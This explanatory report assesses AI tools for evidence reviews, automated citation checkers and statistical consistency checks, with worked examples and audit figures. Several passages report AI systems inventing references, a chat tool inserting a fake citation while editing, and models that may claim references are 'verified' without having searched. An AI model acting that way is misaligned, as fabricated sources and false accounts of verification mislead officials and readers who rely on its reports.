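Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by tagging one catch and counting how many tagged fish turn up in a second. Applied to the overlap between the two reviews, the same method gives 20 × 22 ÷ 4 = 110 eligible studies, of which each review cited about a fifth. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the researchers chose studies independently and that every eligible study was equally easy to find. Famous papers are easier to find, which makes the estimate too low, and search engines that favour different papers make it too high. Still, a minister who received either list would be wrong to think it covered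 most of the research.

Because only one researcher used each method, the test cannot show how much of the difference came from AI. Egan and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the search tools rank papers differently and the researchers judged relevance differently. When the team entered the same question in Google Scholar and Elicit, the first pages of results had no papers in common. But two people working without AI might also have shared only four references, and nobody tested this. The time saving may also reflect one researcher being faster than the other. A test with several researchers using each method on several topics could separate these effects. Egan and colleagues call the exercise effectively a case study and say its results do not generalise.

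The reviews agreed more in their findings than in their sources. Each listed six ways in which new technology affects growth and productivity, and the team matched four of them by theme, along with two of the three conclusions. But some of these matches are loose. Under "cost barriers", the human review found that larger firms can better absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review found that new technology can lower costs and barriers to entry, particularly for smaller firms. An official deciding whether small firms need a subsidy could draw opposite lessons from the two reviews.

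### Rapid reviews for British policymakers

Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy (K4DD) is a programme that produces research summaries for the UK Foreign Office, mostly within one or two months. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten K4DD researchers tried AI on 19 pieces of work between October 2024 and April 2025. Fifteen were rapid evidence reviews, each based on six days of research. The researchers used three tools, which the paper does not name: a chat assistant that used models such as GPT-4, a research assistant for finding and summarising academic papers, and software for managing systematic reviews.

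The researchers placed each piece of work on a grid according to how usable and how useful the tool had been. The tools were "ideal" for four pieces, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for eleven and "no use" for three. They helped most at the start, when researchers were getting to know a subject or clarifying the question. In the final poll, the researchers rated how far they agreed with positive statements about the tools. Their average agreement was 4 out of 5 for speed but 2.9 for quality.

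These are impressions from forms, polls and workshops, and the pilot did not count errors or missed studies. The researchers could not upload documents, for legal and confidentiality reasons, and the programme told them not to use AI to write review text, so the poor ratings are better evidence about scoping and searching than about extraction or synthesis. Avis and colleagues also found that the research assistant favoured well-cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North. This could be a serious fault for a foreign ministry, since the best evidence on a local conflict or land dispute may be a little-cited report by people who live there.

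The design of a project at Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) allowed it to measure Elicit's accuracy. According to the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Healthy Ageing's *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025), the team gave Elicit real policy questions from two research areas, checked its summaries and asked policy teams how useful they were. It then used Elicit to repeat a 2025 study on promoting physical activity among older, disadvantaged people, which gave reviewers something to compare the output with that K4DD lacked. The unit's description gives no results and does not identify the version of Elicit, so the project is not yet evidence for or against the tool.

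### Measured accuracy in medical reviews

Medicine has produced more detailed tests, partly because its reviews follow standard procedures. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research), Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) used Nested Knowledge, an online review platform, to repeat a human review of the costs of advanced pancreatic cancer. They do not name the language model behind the platform. The drug company Astellas paid for the study. The paper appeared in August 2026, but the team had presented results from the project in 2025, so the software is older than the publication date suggests.

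The search produced 1,359 records. Human reviewers screened 52 to train the platform's screening model, which then assessed the other 1,307 alongside a human. The model classified 85 to 90 per cent of them correctly. This figure is not very informative, because the traditional review had kept only 89 records at this stage, so a tool that rejected everything would have been right 93 per cent of the time. Recall, a more informative measure, was between 82 and 87 per cent, and precision was about 40 per cent. The model marked 251 records as relevant, and staff rejected 192 of them.

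Full-text screening went much worse. The AI selected 17 of the 61 studies in the traditional review, or 28 per cent. The platform had no function for this task, so the team used the software to search each paper for a passage matching every eligibility criterion, and counted the paper as included only if the software found all of them. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues think this workaround very likely explains the poor result. The result is fair evidence against using the tool in that way, but not against AI screening of full texts in general.

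The AI extracted 73 per cent of data items correctly on average, but did not extract every item correctly from any paper. About 13 per cent of items were wrong, 8 per cent were missing and most of the rest were incomplete. Of the cost figures, which were the subject of the review, 25 per cent were wrong. The team found no invented data, which it attributes to the platform's restriction to the uploaded papers. A check for fabrication alone would therefore have missed these errors.

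otto-SR, a system that automates most of a systematic review, did much better in its developers' own tests. It used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, according to the UBC Wiki, a site at the University of British Columbia. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compared it with the traditional practice of having two people do each task.

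| Measure | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies kept (sensitivity) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant studies rejected (specificity) | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data items extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The team then ran otto-SR on a full issue of 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. The searches returned 146,276 records. In two days, otto-SR finished work that the team estimates would take one person 12 years. In a later conference abstract with the same title, the team reports that the system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. The added studies made results statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one.

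Changes of that kind could alter medical advice, so it matters why the extra studies were missing. otto-SR updated the reviews as well as reproducing them, so some of the additions may be papers published after the original searches. Others may be studies that the original reviewers missed. If otto-SR wrongly kept 2.1 per cent of irrelevant records, as it did in the screening test, it would also pass about 3,000 of them to the next step. Because the developers had an interest in a good result, a test by an independent team on its own set of reviews would provide stronger evidence.

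The gap between the two studies has several possible causes. otto-SR may have used better models, and its designers built it for full-text screening. The tasks also differed, since studies report costs in many different ways and a reader often has to interpret them. *ReviewPilot* suggests that the design of a system matters too. On a test collection called PERG, the system scored higher than a language model with a single prompt on both screening and extraction. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool either misses items or wrongly adds them:

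F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

None of these numbers describes the text of a finished review. *Completing A Systematic Review in Hours instead of Months* (2025) comes closer. It evaluates a system called InsightAgent on 15 published medical reviews. Clinicians who worked with the system finished a review in 1.5 hours on average and reached 79.7 per cent of the quality of human-written ones. The time saved could justify the lower quality if a specialist will rewrite the draft. Before the draft was used as a source for a public decision, someone would need to find out what lowered its score, because a clumsy paragraph and a wrong dose can lower it by the same amount.

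### Claims from policy reports

Policy reports are harder to test than clinical trials because their claims often combine findings, forecasts and opinions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, built a benchmark in which AI systems judged whether claims were faithful to published research reports. The systems chose among six categories of truthfulness, which allowed for unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions.

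The systems put between 48 and 54 per cent of claims in the right category. Random choice among six equally common categories would be right about 17 per cent of the time, so the systems had some ability to tell the categories apart. Some of the errors were probably minor, such as confusing a partly inaccurate claim with an unsupported one, and a simple true-or-false test might have produced a higher score. But the difference between a finding stated in a report and one that someone could infer from it can matter a great deal to an official.

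RAND's online summary does not name the systems or give the number of claims. It describes the systems as baseline configurations and recommends testing newer reasoning models, so the result does not establish the limit of what current AI can do. The researchers also tried using AI to write the test claims, but had to correct the output substantially. Anyone planning to test a tool with AI-written questions should expect to do the same.

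### AVA's refusals and its users' hours

AVA, the World Bank tool, reduces the risk of unsupported claims by answering only from a library of more than 4,000 of the bank's reports. It divides a query into smaller questions and retrieves relevant passages. A version of GPT-4.1 then drafts an answer, linking each factual claim to a passage. Another model, based on GPT-4o-mini, checks the draft sentence by sentence. It calculates the share of claims that the documents directly support and how far the sources agree. If either score is too low, AVA declines to answer, explains what evidence is lacking and suggests a better question. Otherwise the user receives the answer with links that open each report at the cited page, with the passage highlighted.

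Early in the 2025 trial, when the library held about 50 reports, AVA declined 40 to 70 per cent of queries. After the library grew to over 4,000 reports in July, AVA declined fewer than 10 per cent. Refusals should fall as the library grows if they depend on the available evidence, but the figures do not show whether AVA refused the right questions. Some users disliked the refusals, and one told Karnatak and colleagues that he would turn to Google if AVA repeatedly answered "I don't know".

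The checks test whether a passage supports a claim, but they cannot find contrary evidence outside the library, which a decision-maker also needs. All the reports come from one institution, and one developer made both the drafting and checking models, so neither agreement among the reports nor approval by the checking model is fully independent confirmation.

More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part in the study, which ran from May to August 2025. Of the 118 users who rated AVA at the end, 82 per cent agreed that its answers were accurate and trustworthy. In 20 interviews, nobody reported a mismatch between a claim and its source, but the interviewees opened only some of the sources, typically when a claim was surprising or contained a number. The users' trust may be justified, but measuring AVA's accuracy would require checking a random sample of its citations.

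The evidence on time saved is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. The abstract associates sustained use with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved each week. But Karnatak and colleagues also ran a randomised comparison, giving 2,212 people immediate access to AVA and making 552 wait. At the end, the two groups reported no significant difference in the time that AI tools saved them, and the estimate was about 30 to 45 minutes lower for those offered AVA. The final analysis included only 11 per cent of the people given immediate access and 22 per cent of those who had to wait. Most people who tried AVA used it in a single session, which would also make any benefit hard to detect.

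The favourable figures come from comparing people who returned to AVA with people who used it once. Each person gave a range for the hours that AI saved them in a week. At the low end of the range, estimated savings fell during the study by 2.8 hours among one-time users and by 0.9 hours among returning users. The "gain" of 1.8 hours is the difference between those two falls. At the high end, the difference is 3.3 hours, and neither figure is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The abstract's larger figures match the gap between the groups at the end of the study, without subtracting the gap at the start. People who find AI useful are also more likely to return to it, so the comparison cannot show that AVA saved them time.

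### Human reviewers make mistakes too

Supporters of AI-assisted reviews can fairly object that critics hold these reviews to a standard that human reviewers do not meet. In the otto-SR tests, pairs of human reviewers missed 18 per cent of relevant studies and got a fifth of the extracted data wrong. An agency with six weeks and one analyst should compare an AI-assisted review with the review that the analyst could produce in that time without AI.

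The objection also affects how to read the tests. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues used a human review as the correct answer. If its reviewers overlooked a relevant paper, a tool that found it could lose marks, while a tool that also missed it would not. A better test would have specialists examine every study selected by the tool or the reviewers, without knowing which had selected it, and would check whether the search found some known studies.

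Ten agencies using the same search tool are likely to overlook many of the same papers, whereas ten human teams would overlook different ones. Using people and AI together could reduce the number of missed studies, depending on how much their omissions overlap. Suppose a human team and a tool have the recall rates from the otto-SR test, and the agency keeps every study that either selects. If their omissions are independent, the agency will miss 0.183 × 0.033, or 0.6 per cent, of relevant studies. If the team also misses everything the tool misses, the agency will miss 3.3 per cent, the same as with the tool alone. Developers could show how much the omissions overlap by publishing lists of the studies that the team and the tool each missed. Combining the selections would also mean more reading, since the agency would keep up to 4 per cent of the irrelevant records, about twice as many as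 with either alone.

The case for AI is less settled for policy questions than the otto-SR figures suggest. Those figures come from medical reviews, where databases index most of the research and many studies report results in similar ways. K4DD's researchers worked on contested subjects with scattered evidence and found AI tools much less useful. They also used different and probably weaker tools, so the subjects may not fully explain the gap. An agency can test a current tool on several of its own past questions for which staff already know the important studies.

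The age of the models matters because they have improved quickly. Claude 2, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini all have successors. The K4DD, RAND and health-economics results are hard to update because the published accounts do not fully identify the models. Avis and colleagues describe how two other researchers, Haman and Školník, changed their minds about ChatGPT. In 2023 the pair asked it for a literature review and found that two-thirds of the papers it listed did not exist, so they advised against using it for research. Two years later they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and strongly recommended it, because it was very effective at finding real and influential papers. However, human reviewers are least likely to miss the most influential papers.

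## Automated citation checks

Citation checkers are programs that flag suspect references in a document. Publishers use them to screen manuscripts, and an agency could run one on a consultant's review before relying on the review. Most checkers test whether the cited works exist and their details are right. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a newer framework, CiteTracer, that treats whether a cited work supports the claim as a separate question.

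### How a checker works

The software first finds the reference list and splits each entry into author, title, year, journal and, if there is one, DOI (a permanent code that publishers assign to an article). Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found in *HalluCitation Matters* that a program commonly used for this step often missed references that ran on to another page, and in some cases recovered only about 10 of a paper's 50 references. A checker can't test a reference that was never extracted, and if only half of a title is extracted, the paper will look as if it doesn't exist.

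Next, the software searches for the title or DOI in databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which hold records of scholarly publications. Titles often differ slightly from the record, so the software scores how close they are. Sakai and colleagues used this formula:

title similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to turn one title into the other ÷ length of the longer title)

A score of 0.9 or more counted as a match. Suppose the made-up heater article has a 60-character title. Replacing "heater" with "cooler" changes four characters, so the score is 0.93 and the checker would accept a title about a different appliance. If the database also lists a 40-character subtitle that the reference leaves out, the score falls to 0.6 and the checker would flag a correct reference. Comparing the authors, year and journal as well can catch some of these mistakes.

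Many checkers don't test whether a cited source supports the claim. To do that, the software has to retrieve the source (which may be behind a paywall), find the passages closest to the claim, and use a language model to assess whether they support it.

| Step | Level of verification | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the reference | None yet | The software cuts a title short |
| Search databases | Existence | The databases lack a real work |
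| Score near matches | Description | A similar title passes as the same one |
| Retrieve the text | None yet | Only the abstract is available |
| Judge the passage | Support | The passage has the right topic but another finding |

None of these steps looks for contrary evidence or assesses how strong the source is.

### Why real references raise alarms

A work that is missing from a database may still exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for 111 million references from four research archives and failed to match 4.9 per cent on the first pass. They then used a language model to remove entries that were unlikely to be academic works, and re-extracted the remaining titles. The unmatched share fell to 1.54 per cent, so more than two-thirds of the first failures were not due to fabrication. When the team inspected unmatched references by hand, the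 usual causes were non-academic sources and badly parsed titles.

Official documents cite many non-academic sources, such as council reports and departmental statistics. These usually lack DOIs and structured records, as Karnatak and colleagues point out, so a checker will probably raise more false alarms on a policy report than on a physics paper. Books are hard to match because a database may list the whole book but not the chapter, or a different edition. A non-English work may appear in a reference list under a translated title that shares few letters with the original. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), describes 13 suspicious publications that reporters could not resolve even by hand, some of which cited articles in regional journals in other languages.

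Language models that check references from memory are also less reliable on recent work. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test of citation checkers, found that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 per cent of real references in a set drawn mainly from 2021 to 2023, and 76 per cent of real references from 2024 and 2025. Letting the model search databases did not eliminate the false alarms, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. *HALLMARK* suggests flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or its details conflict with a record, and sending doubtful cases to a person.

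### How common fabricated references are

ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy* reported that a study in *Nature* had found potentially fabricated citations in over 2.5 per cent of academic papers published in 2025, compared with 0.3 per cent in 2024. A *Nature* feature mentioned the figures, but they come from a study by Sakai and colleagues of 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology. The exact rates were 2.59 and 0.28 per cent, and they describe only one area of computer science, which adopted language models early.

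Sakai and colleagues' software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The team checked the flagged papers by hand and confirmed at least one fabricated reference in 295 of them, or 10 per cent. The published rates count only confirmed cases, so the software's false alarms do not inflate them. The rates are more likely to be too low, because the team looked only at references that mentioned the field's own conferences or the preprint archive arXiv.

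ABP Live added that the 2.5 per cent "translates to over 110,000 papers". The 110,000 figure comes from a separate check by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells a citation checker. Its tool screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and reporters read the 100 most suspicious. They found at least one invalid reference in 65 and only genuine ones in 22, with the other 13 unresolved. Applying 65 in 4,000 to the roughly 7 million publications of 2025 gives more than 110,000. Applying 2.5 per cent would give 175,000. The estimate is rough because the sample covered only five large publishers and the reporters did not read several hundred less suspicious papers.

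Larger audits find lower rates. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*, and Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) summarised the results. The team later audited 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing, according to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026).

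| Papers audited | Share with a suspected or confirmed fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| Three language-technology conferences | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Biomedicine | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |
| Physical sciences, engineering and computing | 0.06% in 2023, 0.15% in 2025, 0.23% in early 2026 |

These figures are shares of papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated the share of references. Their estimates for August 2025 were 0.39 per cent on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on the biology archive bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in the biomedical archive PubMed Central and 1.91 per cent on SSRN. SSRN is the closest of the four to policy research because it holds working papers in law and the social sciences.

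The two approaches give very different figures for PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate that its papers gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone. Topaz's team found 4,046 in more than three years of papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it missed any invented reference without one. It counted a reference as fabricated only if the identifier led to a different record and the title was missing from the major databases. Zhao and colleagues assumed that fabrication caused the entire rise in unmatched references since language models became common. Some of that rise has another explanation if authors also began citing more reports and web pages that databases lack. However, Zhao and colleagues think their estimate is low because they matched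 titles leniently. The true number probably lies between the two.

Neither method can show that a particular reference came from a language model, since paper mills and careless authors also produce bad ones. Fabricated references are far more common in raw AI output than in published papers, where authors and editors have had a chance to remove errors. In one experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews containing 176 references, and nearly 20 per cent were fabricated. An official who receives an unchecked AI draft should therefore expect a much higher rate of fabrication than these audits found.

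Later review catches only some fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and estimate that 85 per cent of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. In biomedicine this can affect treatment, because clinical guidelines often rely on review articles, as The Decoder notes.

### Why most flags can be wrong

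South Africa's withdrawn draft policy had at least 6 fabricated references among 67. If the other 61 were real, a checker that catches 95 per cent of fabricated references and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real ones would flag, on average, 5.7 fabricated references and 3.05 real ones. About 65 per cent of its flags would be correct (5.7 ÷ 8.75).

Now suppose only 0.5 per cent of references are fabricated, which is somewhat more than Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv. Among 1,000 references, the checker would flag 4.75 of the 5 fabrications and 49.75 of the 995 real ones, so only about 9 per cent of its flags would be correct. The checker is equally accurate on each kind of reference in both cases, but the longer list contains far more real references that it can wrongly flag. Someone who accused an author of fabrication because of one flag would usually be mistaken.

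Checking 55 flagged references by hand is still much less work than checking 1,000. The danger is that people will skip this step and treat the flags as findings. A press officer could also describe the checker as "95 per cent accurate", which is true but would lead most readers to expect 95 per cent of its flags to be right.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, examined 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 of them, or 6 per cent, were fabricated. In Sakai and colleagues' data, 5 per cent of papers with a single flag contained a confirmed fabrication, compared with 77 per cent of papers with four or more. Parsing errors seldom occur repeatedly in the same paper, so several flags in one paper are much stronger evidence of fabrication than the same number spread across many.

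If a rule is strict enough, most of the references it flags can be fabricated even when fabrications are rare. The physical-sciences audit checked 21.6 million references with DOIs and flagged 1,135. Two experts examined 400 of the flags and confirmed 85.8 per cent. If that sample is typical, the system wrongly flagged about 160 real references, or one in 130,000. The audit does not show how many fabrications the rule missed, and it could not examine references without a DOI. A newspaper that plans to name authors might accept more misses to keep false alarms rare, while an agency screening a draft would probably prefer more false alarms and fewer misses.

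In an interview with 林 (2026) for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz described false alarms as the hardest technical problem in the biomedical audit and put the final system's accuracy at 91 per cent. That figure presumably refers to a sample of difficult or flagged cases. It can't apply to all 97 million references, since that would mean nearly 9 million mistakes, so quoting it as the accuracy of the whole audit would be misleading.

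### Measured accuracy

Badalova and Mayr tested five freely available checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had verified each reference by hand and found problems in 33. RefChecker caught the most, 32, but also flagged 36 of the 71 real references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed almost half of the problems. At these rates, RefChecker would flag about 37 references on a list like South Africa's, which had 6 fabrications. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document, so the ranking of the tools could easily change with other documents.

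Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *CiteAudit*, using 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from scholarly manuscripts, and their own system did best. HALLMARK used 2,526 references and created most of the faulty ones by altering real entries. Twelve of the thirteen main tools it compared were language models without access to a database.

| Checker | Test | Faulty references caught | Real references flagged |
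|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 55% | 28% |
| GPTZero | Shi and colleagues | 72% | 47% |
| CiteAudit (developers' own) | Shi and colleagues | 95% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HALLMARK | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | HALLMARK | 92% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | HALLMARK | 91% | 70% |

The CiteAudit system's rates almost exactly match those of the checker in the worked example, so the example's rates are achievable, at least on the CiteAudit developers' own test. Figures from different tests are not directly comparable, because each test used different references and defined "faulty" differently. For example, if a citation lists a real paper under the wrong conference, some tests count flagging it as a success, while others could reasonably count it as a false alarm. When the HALLMARK team rescored its results under another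 definition, a different checker came first.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best independent tool in the HALLMARK test, misses half of fabricated references. If 2 per cent of references are fabricated, about 16 per cent of those it flags are actually fabricated. A two-stage design did better, catching 99 per cent of faulty references while flagging 4 per cent of real ones. It checked each reference with a rule-based program and used a language model only when the program could not decide. But the researchers built that program alongside the test, and they treat the result as an upper limit.

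Results also depend on conditions that users seldom see. Rewording the instructions changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. When Kim and colleagues ran HALLMARK in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7 per cent of real references. In September it flagged 15 per cent, although the model name and the outside service were the same. A buyer who measured the tool's error rate in May would therefore have had an outdated figure by September.

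Testing a checker on artificial references can hide its false alarms. In the set that Shi and colleagues constructed or took from clean records, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references, but in the real-world set it flagged 48 per cent of the real ones. Shi and colleagues defend their constructed set by showing that GPTZero caught 72 per cent of faulty references in both sets. But GPTZero's false alarm rate rose from 17 per cent on the constructed set to 47 per cent on the real-world set, and false alarms largely determine whether a checker is worth using.

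GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text and checking citations, claims that its citation tool is more than 99 per cent accurate, according to Fortune (2026). However, if 0.5 per cent of references are fabricated, a program that approves every reference would be 99.5 per cent accurate without detecting any of the fabricated ones.

The independent result for GPTZero also needs caution. The company told *Nature* that it had screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to a machine-learning conference and flagged 9,000, or about 1.3 per cent, for manual checking. If it had flagged real references at the 47 per cent rate found in the CiteAudit test, the total would have been over 300,000. The conference screening and the test must have used different versions, settings or kinds of input, or the company filtered the results before anyone checked them. An agency can't assume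 that the product it gets would match either rate.

All these tests check bibliographic details. CiteAudit, despite its subtitle, *You Cited It, But Did You Read It?*, does not measure whether a source supports a claim. The closest evidence on that question is the RAND benchmark described earlier, and its results give little reason to trust an automatic verdict of "supported" without reading the passage.

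### GPTZero's audit of a KPMG report

Companies that sell checkers also use them to investigate other organisations. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines a report on AI and customer service that the consultancy KPMG published in October 2025. GPTZero sorted the report's 45 citations into three groups, which Going Concern quotes: five pointed accurately to real sources, 28 had a real source but a reworded title or false details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to identify.

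The group of 28 fails the description test but at least partly passes the existence test, and the group of 12 is unresolved, so these should not be counted as 40 fabricated references. GPTZero had a commercial interest in a striking result and found the report through an automated search for suspicious documents, so the case can't show how often consultancies make such mistakes. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG used, or how much.

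The more serious finding was that nearly half of the claims in KPMG's report were false, unsupported or attributed to the wrong source, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI* reports that the *Financial Times* verified the inaccuracies. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the newspaper that the report's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading. KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing how it came to be published.

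The report described an Emirates chatbot called Sara that could change passengers' flights, but GPTZero's researchers found that Sara is a robot assistant that can't alter bookings. A citation checker would have missed this error because the sentence had no footnote.

### What a clean result is worth

A clean existence check shows that a report's references are probably real, but it is much weaker evidence that the claims citing them are true. Suppose all true claims in a report cite real works, and one in ten false claims cites a fabricated one. The checker in the worked example would pass 95 per cent of the true claims and 86 per cent of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.1, so a reader who was 50 per cent confident in a claim before the check should be 52 per cent confident after it passes.

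ABP Live's sentence about *Nature* would pass such a check because the journal and its feature exist and the percentages appear in the feature. But ABP Live named the wrong study and extended the result from three conferences to all of science.

People misreported sources long before language models. Naddaf and Quill list mismatches between a cited work and the citing paper's description of it among the older problems of academic publishing, and Greenberg found examples in the muscle-disease literature. A fair test of AI-written references would compare their support errors, where a real source does not support the claim it is cited for, with those in human-written documents of the same kind. Removing every fabricated reference would not fix these errors in either kind of document.

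### When the writer is also the checker

An official may save time by asking the model that wrote a review to check its own references. If the model answers from memory, the same associations that led it to invent a reference can lead it to judge that reference genuine. This is the most direct form of the correlated error described earlier. Suppose the checker in the worked example catches 95 per cent of other systems' fabrications but only half of its own. On a list of 67 references with 6 fabrications, it would miss an average of 3 if it had written the list itself, compared with 0.3 if another system had. About one in 20 approved references would then be fabricated, instead of one in 200. The figure of one half is hypothetical, but an agency could measure the real one by testing a model on a mixture of its own and other models' references.

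Searching a database helps because its records do not come from the model, but the search has to actually take place. When Shi and colleagues tested several commercial models through their web interfaces, the models did not reliably carry out verifiable searches, even when explicitly told to. A user should therefore ask for the matching record and open it, since the model may generate the word "verified" without having searched. Even a matching record does not provide an independent check of what the source says, since the same model may misread the source again.

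Further editing can also invalidate a reference check. Topaz told 林 that he had once used an AI chat tool to polish a commentary and had checked all the references because he knew such tools invent them. A journal editor then questioned one, which turned out to be a fake the tool had inserted. The safest time to check references is after the model has made its last change.

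## Automated consistency analyses

Automated consistency analyses check the numbers within a study, look for contradictions between documents, and rate how well evidence supports a conclusion. They look for errors that a citation checker can miss, such as an impossible average in a real study. Arithmetic can often settle whether a study's numbers agree. Automated verdicts on the other two tasks are harder to verify, because deciding whether a regulation conflicts with a statute takes legal interpretation, and rating evidence takes knowledge of research methods.

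### Recomputing a study's numbers

statcheck is a program that finds the results of significance tests in a paper and recalculates their p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Suppose a made-up heater study reports "t(28) = 1.90, p = .03". The test statistic (1.90) and the degrees of freedom (28, a number that depends on the sample size) determine the p-value, which is 0.07 for an ordinary two-sided test. This is a gross inconsistency, because the reported result is significant and the recalculated one isn't. But if the researchers ran a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, 0.03 is correct and their only fault was not mentioning it.

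Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. The rates per p-value were much lower, at 9.7 and 1.4 per cent, according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*. A paper with dozens of tests has dozens of chances to contain a mistake, so the per-paper rates make errors seem more common than they are.

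Statcheck is fairly accurate. Validation studies cited in *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* put its sensitivity above 83 per cent and its specificity above 96 per cent. However, it can only check results it can read. In *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy*, it recognised no results in 46 of 220 papers, because their authors had reported them incompletely or in a different format.

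The same study found one article in which all 15 tests of one type were inconsistent. One result had 120 degrees of freedom, a test statistic of 9.8 and a reported p-value of 0.002, but statcheck calculated a p-value of 1. The researchers suspected that the article gave the wrong degrees of freedom. With one degree of freedom the p-value would be 0.002, as reported, so somebody may have written the sample size where the degrees of freedom should be, an error that would not change the conclusion.

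The GRIM test (short for granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported average is possible. Suppose 20 tenants rate their heater's safety in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and a report gives the average as 3.48. The ratings must add up to a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. It could be 3.45 or 3.50, but not 3.48.

This result depends on the report describing its data correctly. If 21 tenants answered, a total of 73 gives 3.476, which rounds to 3.48. If 20 tenants each answered five questions and the report averaged all 100 answers, a total of 348 gives exactly 3.48. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, attributes impossible averages mostly to carelessness and rarely to dishonesty.

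GRIM works best on small samples. With 20 answers, only 20 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible averages, so the test would catch about 80 per cent of averages that were wrong at random. With 90 answers, it would catch about 10 per cent. With 100 or more, every two-decimal value is possible, so the test cannot catch any errors. *Statistical heartburn* explains this limit in its critique of four pizza papers from a Cornell University laboratory. Brown and Heathers, who introduced the method in *The GRIM Test* (2017), could apply it to only 71 of 260 recent psychology articles. They found at least one inconsistent average in 36 of the 71, and several in 16.

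### Language models that look for errors

statcheck and GRIM each test one thing, though packages such as Metacheck aim to combine several automated checks, according to *Kurate* (2026). A language model can look for wrong formulas, mislabelled figures and contradictory statements in a single reading, but its flags are less dependable. For error finders, recall is the share of known errors found and precision is the share of flags that are correct.

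*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers containing 91 errors, all acknowledged by the papers' authors and serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models tested, found 21 per cent of the errors, and only 6 per cent of the problems it reported matched one of them. In a materials-science paper, o3 reported a contradiction between acid concentrations of 0.006–0.016 M and 0.2 M. Both figures were correct, because the lower one was for the final mixture and the higher one for the acid before mixing.

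*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reported far higher precision. The researchers used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, with a second GPT-5 pass to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99 per cent of papers. The researchers examined 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had co-written, and the checker found 60 per cent of them.

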